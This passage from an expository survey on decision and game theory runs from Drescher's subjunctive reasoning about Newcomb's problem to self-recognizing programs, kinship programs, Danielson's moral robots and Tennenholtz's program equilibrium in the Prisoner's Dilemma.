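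Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Drescher compares this to complaining about an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. He finds the complaint suspect in Newcomb's problem because you know about the rigging before you choose, while the exam-taker doesn't. But a causal theorist could accept that an exam-taker who knew should write wrong answers, since his answers cause his mark. In Newcomb's problem, knowing about the rigging helps only if the subjunctive link is a reason to act, which the causal theorist denies.

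Drescher also imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box. You know without asking that the friend would say taking both boxes will leave you richer, because the contents are already fixed. This makes one-boxing look foolish. To defend it, Drescher has to reject the friend's advice, and the same advice when you can see into the box yourself.

### When both boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in 1978. If the agent can see what is in the boxes, the predictor's rule has to be stated carefully. Schwarz uses a simple rule: a demon puts the million in a box if she predicts that the participant will take only that box. Under this rule, no prediction can be right about a participant who takes both boxes when he sees the million but takes only the million's box when he sees that it is empty.

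Drescher's rule avoids this. The predictor simulates what you would do *if you saw a million dollars in the larger box*. He puts the million there if the simulation shows that you would then take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. What you would do on seeing an empty box has no effect on the prediction. If the predictor is never wrong, there are four possible policies:

| If you see the million | If you see an empty box | What the predictor does | You get |
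|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Leaves it empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |

Drescher argues that you should leave the thousand even if you see the million. If you took both boxes, the state of the world at the time of the snapshot would have been one that leads to your taking both on seeing a million, and the predictor would have left the million-dollar box empty. So the box would not contain a million, "even though in fact it does, and even though that can't change". Drescher admits that this is too counterintuitive to defend fully in a short talk, but points out that people who disagree with him never get to see the million.

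Since the predictor is never wrong, nobody who sees the million takes both boxes. The advice not to take both is still useful, because Drescher's one-boxer rejects the thousand by working out what would happen if it took it too. In the same way, the agent by the cliff stays safe by working out what would happen if it walked off.

Schwarz thinks the rational choice is to take both boxes, because this guarantees the extra money. The evidential theorist agrees here, because once she has seen the million, she is certain of it whichever act she considers. Taking both is therefore worth $1,001,000 to her and taking one $1,000,000. The predictor foresees that she would take both, so she gets only $1,000. Drescher called the theory in his book "modified evidentialist", and this case shows how large the modification is. An ordinary evidential theorist uses everything she has observed to work out what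 her act indicates, whereas Drescher's agent lets the supposition that she acts differently override what she can see.

The two kinds of one-boxer may be easy to confuse. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also favoured leaving the thousand when both boxes are transparent.

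### Two players who can solve the problem

Drescher acknowledged that his predictor is physically implausible, so he moved on to a Prisoner's Dilemma that doesn't need one. If both players cooperate they get $99 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. A lone defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Each player therefore gets $1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Drescher stipulates that both players can find the correct answer, meaning the choice that maximizes their own expected payoff, and that both know this about each other. As one of these players, I solve the problem correctly, so if I were to cooperate, that would be what correct solvers do, and the other player would cooperate too. If I were to defect, so would she. I therefore compare $99 for mutual cooperation with $1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. I can predict her choice the same way I can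 predict her answer to an addition problem, by solving it myself.

This is close to Hofstadter's argument, which compared two unanimous outcomes even though reason might already have ruled one of them out. Drescher's account of choice partly answers that worry, because every choice machine has to compare outcomes that will never happen in order to choose. But the account doesn't answer Binmore's objection that a player who cooperated by mistake would do so alone. When Drescher supposes that he cooperates, he holds fixed that he is solving the problem correctly, whereas Binmore holds the other player's move fixed. Drescher prefers his own way mainly because the alternative leaves two rational players regretting their rationality.

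Drescher was less sure about players who are not perfectly rational. He hoped that a weaker link between their choices would still justify cooperation, but knew of no satisfactory treatment. His payoffs make cooperation easier to justify than the ones used earlier. If *q* is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as I do, cooperating has an evidential value of 99*q* and defecting has 100 − 99*q*. Cooperating is better if *q* is above about 50.5%, compared with 71% when the payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and 0. This calculation treats the link as a probability, though, and Drescher didn't explain how to measure its strength.

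### Benefactors who are not beneficiaries

Two people rarely face exactly the same choice about each other, so Drescher extended the argument to cases where the person I help is not the person who helps me. My decision whether to help one person may correspond to a different person's decision whether to help me.

His payoffs suit this extension because they are the same as if each player began with $1 and could give it up so that the other got $99. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla each have $1. Ann can give hers up so that Bob gets $99, Bob can do the same for Carla, and Carla can do the same for Ann. If all three give, each ends up with $99, and if none does, each keeps $1. Bob can't repay Ann, but if all three are solving the same problem, she can reason that Carla would give if she did.

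Drescher thinks this holds even if your benefactors never learn what you did, and even if you already know they have helped you. Suppose Carla has given and Ann already has the $99. Ann will have $100 if she keeps her dollar and $99 if she passes it on. Drescher compares her position to seeing the million in the transparent box, and thinks she should pass the dollar on. Hofstadter's symmetry seems to fail here, because Ann now knows something that Carla may not have known when she chose. To restore it, one has to compare rules for choosing, such as "give, whether or not someone has already given to you", and suppose that Ann and Carla settle on the same rule. Hobbes's Foole would then have a reason to keep his side of an agreement after the other party had kept theirs.

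Drescher derived an ethical rule from cases like this, which is to treat others as you would like others to treat you in similar situations. Clark describes it as a rational basis for the golden rule and Kant's categorical imperative that assumes only physical agents pursuing their goals. In the book, Drescher contrasts the question "What's in it for me?", which is about causal self-interest, with "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" He considers the second question self-interested too, because Ann gives up her dollar for the sake of the $99 that depends subjunctively on her giving.

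The rule also protects some of the people whom Gauthier's theory leaves out because they have nothing to offer. Drescher can argue that a strong person should spare a weak one if someone even stronger is making a corresponding decision about the strong person. But this argument works only if that third person exists and reasons in the same way.

### Which links count

Drescher gave no formal test for when a subjunctive link is a reason to act. Clark mentions that the book approaches Newcomb's problem through an example about crossing a street safely. A similar case shows why a test is needed. Suppose a careful woman crosses only when the road is clear. Her crossing is correlated with a clear road about as reliably as a choice is with a good prediction of it. But if she sees a lorry coming, she shouldn't step out on the grounds that the road would then be clear.

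Drescher's side has a good answer to this. The woman's crossing goes together with a clear road only because she looks first and acts on what she sees. If she stepped out in order to make the road clear, the connection would break. The predictor's simulation includes whatever reasoning she uses, so reasoning this way doesn't break the connection between the simulation and her choice.

The smoking lesion is a harder case for Drescher's account. In a deterministic world, if a smoker had abstained, the past would have been different in some way, and she might not have had the lesion. The raised-hand argument doesn't establish which parts of the past would have differed. Timeless and functional decision theory avoid this difficulty by counting only links through a shared computation.

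Drescher acknowledged in his talk that he had no precise theory. He offered his cases as "intuition pumps", Daniel Dennett's term for stories meant to draw out a judgment, and as tests that a successful theory should pass. He hoped that Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were close to such a theory. Dai later reported that Drescher had come to regard both the book's approach and a newer one, which Drescher called "meta-circular", as inadequate. Drescher thought updateless decision theory was more promising, though possibly not right either.

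### Causation, correlation or something between

In April 2009, a reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog accepted Drescher's conclusions but could not see what a subjunctive relation was, since it seemed to lie somewhere between causation and correlation. It behaved so much like causation that, if it was not causation, the reviewer saw no reason to treat it as more than a correlation. The reviewer preferred to call it causation and to say that taking one box *causes* the money to be there. Dai also had trouble understanding the relation, and it worried him that neither causal nor evidential theorists had bothered to respond to it.

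Drescher can distinguish his relation from causation by what happens when something interferes with the act. If a gust of wind knocked the second box out of your hands, you would leave with one box, but the predictor's simulation of your *choice* would be the same. The relation also differs from mere correlation, since some correlations disappear when an agent tries to use them, as the example of the careful woman at the roadside shows. Leslie's "quasi-causing" was an earlier relation of this kind. These distinctions show only that a third relation is possible. Yudkowsky thought Drescher had made partial progress towards a solution but had not defined anything precisely, and he suspected that Drescher would agree.

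### How much morality follows

Yudkowsky had talked with Drescher at length and thought he was trying to derive "way too much 'ought'" from this kind of decision theory, even treating it as the source of morality. Ann's case shows the difficulty. If Carla gave her dollar out of affection or habit, her giving doesn't depend on the reasoning Ann is now doing, so the argument gives Ann no reason to pass anything on. Much ordinary kindness probably comes from affection or habit too. The argument also gives a person no reason to be kind to an animal unless some other agent's treatment of that person depends on the same reasoning.

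In his talk, Drescher claimed less than his chapter title, "Deriving Ought From Is", might suggest. He concluded only that agents should *sometimes* help others even when this leaves them worse off overall, and he described his argument about ideally rational players as getting a foot in the door. Yudkowsky's objection does not refute this more modest claim, but most of morality still needs another explanation.

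Dai thought the same chapter had a fatal flaw because Drescher moved too quickly from Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the incentives are different. The predictor gains nothing if his prediction fails to match your choice, while each prisoner would gain by defecting against a cooperator. Each prisoner therefore has a reason to look for a way to break the symmetry that the argument relies on. Yudkowsky agreed that this makes the dilemma more complicated, but suggested treating the search for a way to defect as itself a defection, or a probable one. A player who starts searching should then expect the other to search too.

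### The people Drescher drew on

Drescher's book discusses Hofstadter's superrationality and Kavka's toxin puzzle. According to the Bayesian Investor reviewer, Drescher argued that his reasoning about Newcomb's problem supports superrationality better than any earlier argument had. The reviewer thought Drescher came closest to a satisfactory account of choice when discussing the toxin puzzle, but then backed away from it.

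In the talk, Drescher credits Hofstadter with the assumption that all the players are rational and know it. He says that many authors had connected the Prisoner's Dilemma with the golden rule and the categorical imperative, but doesn't name them. He doesn't mention Nozick, or Gauthier, whose project closely resembled his own.

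## Players modelled as computer programs and Turing machines

Hofstadter and Drescher assumed that the players reason alike and know it, but neither gave the players a way to check. In the 1970s and 1980s, several game theorists studied players who can respond to each other's way of choosing. The first players followed simple rules, and later ones were computer programs that read each other's text.

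### Nigel Howard's metagames

In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), the game theorist Nigel Howard built larger games, which he called **metagames**, on top of an ordinary one. In a metagame, a player replaces the simple move with a rule for responding to the other player's choice. (Nigel Howard is not the J. V. Howard whose paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma came up earlier.)

Suppose that player Two can respond to player One's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. She has four possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game with this structure, and with the usual payoffs it looks like this, with One's payoff first:

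| | Two always cooperates | Two always defects | Two copies One | Two does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **One defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If Player Two copies Player One's move, Player One does best by cooperating, but then Player Two would get 5 instead of 3 by always defecting.

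Now suppose One can respond to Two's rule. He can cooperate or defect against each of her four rules, so he has 2⁴ = 16 rules of his own. Suppose he cooperates if she copies and defects otherwise. Copying gets her 3, while her other rules get her at most 1. One gets 3 by cooperating with a copier and would get 1 by defecting. Neither can do better by changing rules, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Rapoport came to prefer this kind of solution to the argument from symmetry.

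But the process need not stop there. Player Two could choose a move in response to each of Player One's sixteen rules, which would give her 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and Player One could then respond to those. The players also can't both respond to each other at the same level. If each copies the other, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy their rules, and if one copies while the other does the opposite, no pair of moves does. Nigel Howard avoided this circularity by having each rule respond only to rules from the level below. But when two people choose once, at the same time, nothing determines whose rule responds to whose.

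### A tournament of readable programs

J. V. Howard replaced the players with computer programs in 1988. He took the idea from Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other about 200 times and could remember an opponent's earlier moves. In Howard's imaginary tournament, programs can't recognize individual opponents, but each receives the other's full text before it chooses. Howard credited Binmore with the idea of studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a program's entire text as a single number.

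The obvious way for a program to use its opponent's text is to simulate what the opponent will do. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. J. V. Howard therefore required every program to answer within a fixed time. He then observed that simulation seems unnecessary, since defecting gives a better result whatever the opponent does.

He then described a program, which he called MIRROR, that does better than one that always defects. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. In his version of the game, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play the other nine once. Each defector gets 1 from each game, or 9 in all. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from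 each of the five defectors, or 13 in all.

### How a program can contain its own description

MIRROR needs a copy of its own text to compare with the opponent's. It can't quote itself in full, because the quotation would have to contain itself. J. V. Howard solved this by writing a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program uses the quotation twice, first to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted words, and then to check that the rest is those words again in quotation marks. Programmers call this technique **quining**, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

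J. V. Howard also wrote a working 37-line version in BASIC. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen store those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through the stored lines twice, first to check the opponent's instructions and then its data.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that one can always write a program as though it already had its own text. His **recursion theorem** implies that for any computable function *f* of two inputs, there is a program *e* that outputs *f*(*e*, *y*) on every input *y*.

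To see why, take a program *B* with two inputs, *p* and *y*. *B* first writes out the text of a new program, "run *p*, with *p* as the first input and whatever you receive as the second". Call that text *q*. *B* then computes *f*(*q*, *y*). Let *e* be the program "run *B*, with *B* as the first input and whatever you receive as the second". When *e* receives *y*, it runs *B* on *B* and *y*. *B* then writes out the text of *e*, so it computes *f*(*e*, *y*).

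For the self-recognizing program, let *f*(*e*, *y*) be "cooperate" if *y* is identical to *e*, and "defect" if it isn't.

### Why the self-recognizing program is an equilibrium

The economist R. P. McAfee had found the same program in an unpublished paper of 1984, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". J. V. Howard learned of this only as his own paper was about to go to print, and added a note saying so. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), McAfee wrote his version as a formula in the theory of computable functions. They call the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of copies of itself. (The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published it again in 2004, and Vladimir Slepnev posted a version on LessWrong in 2009.)

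Suppose your opponent has submitted the self-recognizing program *M*, and the payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and 0.

1. If you submit *M* too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and you get 3.
2. If you submit any other program, the texts don't match, so *M* defects.
3. Your program then gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.
4. So *M* gets you 3 and every other program gets you at most 1.

The same is true for your opponent. Neither of you can gain by submitting a different program, so the two copies of *M* form a Nash equilibrium. *M* is also safe against other programs, since it never cooperates with one that defects against it.

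Mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The economist Mikio Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds the self-recognizing program to the game as a third strategy. With the payoffs used here, his table becomes:

| | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other is self-recognizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
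| **You always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **You are self-recognizing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players always defect, neither gains by switching, but this equilibrium isn't stable in an evolving population. If a few self-recognizing programs enter a population of defectors, they get 1 against defectors, just as the defectors do, but 3 when they meet each other. Defectors that enter a population of self-recognizing programs get 1 in every game while the others mostly get 3, so the defectors die out.

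J. V. Howard cited Hofstadter's June 1983 column as a recent statement of the argument from symmetry, and thought his own tournament made that argument "completely clear". The tournament replaces the assumption that the players are alike with something they can check, and it doesn't require either of them to be rational. But it also changes the game, because the person who submits *M* causes the other copy to cooperate when that copy reads her submission. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend submitting *M* while still rejecting Hofstadter's argument, which has no earlier stage where one player's choice affects the other's.

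### What one added comment does

Suppose two programmers submit the self-recognizing program, but one adds a comment, a line of explanation that the computer ignores, and updates the stored text so that her program still recognizes its own copies. The two programs follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and get 1 each. J. V. Howard pointed out that a few extra spaces have the same effect. He expected a population to split into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against others almost exactly like them, and remarked that this is "scarcely unknown in the real world". LaVictoire and colleagues observe that Howard's program and McAfee's would have defected against each other.

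If the programmer adds the comment but forgets to update the stored text, she does worse. Her program cooperates with the original, which sees a different text and defects, so she gets 0. Her program also defects against its own copies, because they contain the comment too.

J. V. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could cooperate even if they differed in everything else. He compared the shared subroutine to a gene, and used the idea to answer the objection that two identical programs are really a single player and so have no genuine game between them. He also described a pair of programs that cooperate with each other although neither cooperates with its own copies. Being the same individual, or even being related, can't explain why such a pair cooperates.

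### Nakayama's kinship programs

Ideally, a program would cooperate with every program that behaves as it does, even if the other program's code is different. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), explains why this is impossible. Two programs behave alike only if they give the same output on every possible input, and no program can check infinitely many inputs. More generally, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program text, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does.

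Nakayama therefore settled for a narrower relation, based on a fixed list of redundant instructions that have no effect when added to the end of a program. Two programs are **kin** if both come from the same ancestor by adding instructions from this list. A program can decide in a finite number of steps whether two programs are kin by decoding their texts, removing the added instructions and comparing what remains. By the recursion theorem, there is then a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent is kin to it. All its kin do the same, so they all cooperate with one another. With two redundant instructions, the ancestor has two descendants with one added instruction, four with two, eight with three, and so on without limit.

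The drawback of this repair is that for every kinship program *K*, another program gives the same answers as *K* to every opponent but isn't kin to it. This second program cooperates with *K* and all *K*'s kin, but they treat it as non-kin and defect, so it gets 0 each time. It also defects against its own copies. In a later paper, Nakayama concludes that such "altruists" would die out while kinship programs would survive. He attributes the altruists' existence to the limits of computation, because if a program could recognize every program that behaves as it does, they would count as kin.

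A family of kinship programs also defects against every other family. It can't extend its cooperation to all kinship programs because, by Rice's theorem, it can't decide which programs those are. Nakayama didn't regard this as a defect, since people who are not kin may not cooperate either. But his programs still depend on their programmers having started from the same text and chosen the same list of harmless additions, which programmers who had never been in contact could do only by luck.

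### Programs that predict each other

J. V. Howard also considered programs that predict their opponents instead of comparing texts. Suppose some programs run on computers fast enough that they always have time to work out what a slower program will do against them. A fast program could then play whatever the slow one is going to play, a strategy he called TAT-FOR-TAT. This is the copying rule from the first level of Nigel Howard's metagames. The slow program is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's problem. Its predictor will match whatever it does, so it should cooperate despite the dominance argument for defecting.

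For this to work, the slow program has to identify its opponent. J. V. Howard imagined that the slow program's writer has a listing of the fast program and stores it in the slow program as data. The slow program cooperates if its opponent matches that listing or is a copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If several people write slow programs this way, each type will cooperate with its own copies and with the fast programs, but not with the other slow types. The fast programs do best because every program cooperates with them.

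A faster computer could overtake them in turn. J. V. Howard described a series of programs that simulate their opponent for *N* steps, copy its choice if it has reached one, and otherwise defect. For any program that eventually stops, one in this series with a large enough *N* can predict it, but no single "godlike program" can predict all the others.

### Binmore's Turing machines

The previous year, Binmore (1987) had used Turing machines in *Modeling Rational Players* to examine what game theorists mean by a rational player. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Binmore was dissatisfied with the state of the theory because, for games in which one player's move may convey information to others, he could easily name at least ten rival kinds of equilibrium, each with a serious case for being the right one.

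LaVictoire and colleagues quote Binmore's argument that a rational player must be able to handle opponents who reason differently. A player who can't is like the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore thought rationality should include the ability to exploit bad play. He added that if the players are Turing machines, we can suppose they exchange Gödel numbers before the game begins.

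He also argued that no machine can meet this standard against every opponent. His proof is a diagonal argument, in which he takes any supposedly perfect machine and constructs an opponent designed to defeat it. The game of Chicken gives a simple version, because the correct choice is always the opposite of the other driver's.

1. Suppose a machine *R* reads any opponent's Gödel number and always makes the correct choice.
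2. Build an opponent *N* that contains its own description, works out what *R* will do against *N*, and does the same.
3. If *R* swerves, *N* swerves too, so *R* should have gone straight.
4. If *R* goes straight, so does *N*, so *R* should have swerved.
5. *R* is wrong either way, so no such machine exists.

The argument requires *R* to reach an answer, since otherwise *N* would run forever waiting for it. But a machine that never answers also fails to choose correctly.

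This proof counts *R*'s choice as wrong because it holds *N*'s actual move fixed. If one instead asks which choice would turn out best against a copier, *R* should swerve and get 3, the most it can get against *N*, because it would lose 10 by going straight. The result therefore depends on the independence assumption that Binmore and the defenders of symmetry disagree about.

The argument also doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a machine that always defects makes the correct choice, in Binmore's sense, against every opponent. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Binmore continued to reject cooperation there as irrational. By his standard, a self-recognizing program makes a mistake when it meets its copy, because the copy is cooperating and defection would bring 5 instead of 3. The program's author can reply that a program which defected at that point would have a different text,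 so its opponent would have defected too. Both claims can be true, since Binmore's is about choosing a move and the programmer's is about choosing a program. Binmore could accept that two copies of *M* are in equilibrium when people submit programs, and still say, as he did against Gauthier, that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no earlier stage at which anyone could make such a commitment.

### Which restrictions restore rational play

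The economist Luca Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved more generally that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He showed that this holds even without opponents built only to cause trouble, when all the machines are trying to optimize. He took the reason to be that a machine can't always decide whether another player is rational.

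Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, restricted the games as well as the opponents. He considered two agents who choose using algorithms that are common knowledge. If they play only games from a certain solvable class, and each faces only opponents with rational algorithms, both can act rationally, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible in many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational in all of them.

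Canning's positive result does not meet Binmore's requirement that a rational player be able to exploit opponents who play badly. It also does not support cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

### Machines with limited memory

In the same years, other economists used machines to study repeated games. They modelled each player as a **finite automaton**, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's last move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. These machines respond to their opponents' past moves but can't read their opponents' rules. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) covers them in separate chapters from the work on computability.

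Abraham Neyman used such machines in 1985 to explain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Suppose two players meet 100 times, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. An unrestricted player would do better by defecting only in round 100, but a machine needs 100 states to count that far. With only 99 states, it would have to defect by round 99. If it defects in round 99, it gets 5 in that round and 1 in the last, which is no more than the 3 + 3 it would have got by cooperating. Cooperation in every round is therefore a Nash equilibrium if both machines are limited to 99 states.

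Rubinstein found in 1986 that limited memory can also undermine cooperation. He studied an endlessly repeated game in which players prefer a simpler machine if it earns the same payoff. Two tit-for-tat machines would cooperate forever and never use the state that punishes defection. Either player could save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates, and the other would then do better by defecting. Two tit-for-tat machines are therefore not in equilibrium, and more generally, no machine in Rubinstein's equilibria has a punishment state that it never uses.

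In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Zame and Nachbar (1996) point out a difficulty with using finite automata as the standard of what a player can compute. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it. Yet if the players may be Turing machines, some of their strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have no best response that any Turing machine can carry out.

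## From readable dispositions to programs that read each other

J. V. Howard's and Nakayama's programs cooperate only with copies or relatives of themselves. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson tried to write programs that, like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, cooperate with anyone willing to cooperate in return. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson sided with Gauthier and McClennen and tested their view by entering "moral robots" against amoral competitors in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. According to Philipps's *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994), the players were Prolog programs that could recognize each other's strategies and so predict each other's moves.

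Danielson once spent most of a weekend on a program he was sure would beat tit-for-tat in the repeated game, but it failed. He still didn't consider tit-for-tat moral, because it cooperates only for the sake of later rounds. He wanted programs that would cooperate even when there were no later rounds.

### Conditional and reciprocal cooperators

Danielson's **conditional cooperator** is his version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer. It cooperates if its opponent would cooperate in response, and otherwise defects. His **reciprocal cooperator** cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with a cooperator and would also defect against a defector.

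The two programs differ when they meet an opponent that always cooperates. The conditional cooperator finds that the opponent would cooperate in return, so it cooperates and gets 3. The reciprocal cooperator also finds that it could defect without losing that cooperation, so it defects and gets 5. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

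With the usual payoffs, each program on the left gets the following against each opponent:

| | Always cooperates | Conditional | Reciprocal | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These tests are hard to program because two programs that each try to predict the other may never finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Danielson wrote approximations of both cooperators, and that each cooperates with copies of itself. These approximations would still loop forever against some programs.

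### Exploiting the unconditional cooperator

Danielson thought Gauthier's argument had a gap. If cooperation is rational because it brings cooperation in return, a player has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate anyway. The reciprocal cooperator therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, and cooperates only when it must do so to get cooperation in return.

Gauthier replied that such a player would be a "moral monster". Danielson answered that, in a population, conditional cooperators indirectly sustain straight maximizers, because they support the unconditional cooperators that straight maximizers survive by exploiting.

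The payoffs in the table show this. Suppose that 40% of a population always cooperate, 30% are conditional cooperators and 30% always defect. If they meet at random, a conditional cooperator averages 2.4 and a defector 2.6. In general, conditional cooperators do better than defectors only if they outnumber unconditional cooperators. If reciprocal cooperators take the place of the conditional ones, they average 3.2, while the defectors still get 2.6 and the unconditional cooperators fall from 2.1 to 1.2. Reciprocal cooperators do better than defectors in any such mixture, because they also exploit unconditional cooperators but cooperate with one another. As the unconditional cooperators die out, the defectors have fewer players to exploit.

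Philipps repeats Gauthier's illustration of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps argues that the same policy applied to people would mean getting rid of the weak so that the wicked have nobody to prey on. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. This is a serious objection to Danielson's project of showing that it is rational to be moral, but it doesn't show that the reciprocal cooperator plays badly.

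Success in a tournament is also weak evidence for any one rule. Philipps points out that the players who prosper in Chicken yield to tough opponents and stand firm against soft ones, as bullies do. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, acknowledges that many different reciprocal strategies can survive evolutionary pressure.

### The link in print

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz connected this work with the theory of equilibrium. He writes that his approach gives a rigorous way to implement conditional moves of the kind discussed by "Howard and Danielson". A footnote cites the section on transparency in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma. That section now discusses Gauthier's transparent agents, Nigel Howard's metagames and Danielson's programs, and briefly recommends J. V. Howard's paper. Tennenholtz doesn't say which Howard he means,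 and his references include nothing by Danielson or either Howard.

The footnote therefore shows that Tennenholtz knew of a resemblance, but not that he took the idea from Danielson. He credited John von Neumann, who had explained in a 1945 report on computer design that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz thought this would matter in the new internet economy, where people might send software to act for them. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Both do better if both allow it than if neither does, but each does better still by refusing while the other allows it.

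### Mutual cooperation as a program equilibrium

A **program equilibrium** is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

Tennenholtz proved that mutual cooperation can result from such an equilibrium in any Prisoner's Dilemma. His program is the self-recognizing one that McAfee and J. V. Howard had found in the 1980s, and the proof is the same. If both players submit it, each gets the payoff for mutual cooperation. A player who submits anything else faces defection, so she gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower.

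Tennenholtz's language has built-in names for each player's program, so his version can compare them in a single line without containing its own text. The language also has no loops, so every program halts. Tennenholtz's program only has to compare two files, whereas Danielson's programs had to predict an opponent's behaviour.

### Every payoff above the threat point

Tennenholtz's main result is that, in any game with finitely many players and moves, some program equilibrium produces a given set of payoffs if and only if those payoffs are feasible and give every player at least her threat point. A set of payoffs is **feasible** if the players can get it, on average, by each independently choosing moves with certain probabilities. A player's **threat point** is the lowest payoff that the others can hold her to if she responds to them as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1,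 because the worst the other player can do is defect, and her best response is to defect too.

Take an uneven pair of payoffs, 1.5 for Ann and 4 for Ben. They can get these if Ann always cooperates and Ben cooperates half the time:

- Ann gets 3 when Ben cooperates and 0 when he defects, which averages 1.5.
- Ben gets 3 when he cooperates and 5 when he defects, which averages 4.

Both submit the same program:

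1. If the other player's text differs from this one, defect.
2. Otherwise, if this program is playing for Ann, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, cooperate with probability ½.

If either player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Ann can't avoid this by submitting a copy with a probability fairer to Ben, because the texts would no longer match. Neither can gain by switching, so the uneven bargain is an equilibrium.

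The same method works for any game. Each player's program contains the agreed strategies and the strategies that would hold each player to her threat point. If all the programs have the same text, each plays its part in the agreement. If one player's program differs, the others play the strategies that hold her to her threat point, which is no more than she gets under the agreement.

There is also a limit to how uneven a bargain can be. If Ann always cooperates and Ben cooperates with probability *q*, Ann gets 3*q* and Ben gets 5 − 2*q*. At *q* = ⅓ she gets exactly 1. If *q* were lower, she would do better to submit a program that always defects, which guarantees her at least 1. In any two-player game, each player can secure her threat point with a program that ignores the other's text and plays her safest mixture of moves, so no equilibrium can give a player less than her threat point.

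Economists call results like this "folk theorems". They had long known that self-interested players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome of a repeated game by threatening to punish anyone who deviates, in later rounds. Tennenholtz's programs include the punishment in their code, so the game needs only one round.

Programs that read each other can sustain payoffs of 3 each, 1.5 and 4, or 1 each in equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to favour any one of these outcomes. Danielson's encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* describes the same problem in repeated games, where tit-for-tat is only one of infinitely many equilibria. He says that game theory therefore changes the question for ethics from which principle is best to which of many workable norms to choose. Gauthier had a bargaining principle for making that choice, but Tennenholtz does not explain how players would agree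 on the text of the matching programs they must submit.

### Shared chance and long computations

Players who randomize separately cannot achieve some outcomes. Suppose a lone defector gets 10 instead of 5. If each player rolls their own dice, as in the calculation for Hofstadter's superrational players, they can get at most about 3.67 each on average. If they instead use a single coin toss to decide which of them defects, they get 5 each on average.

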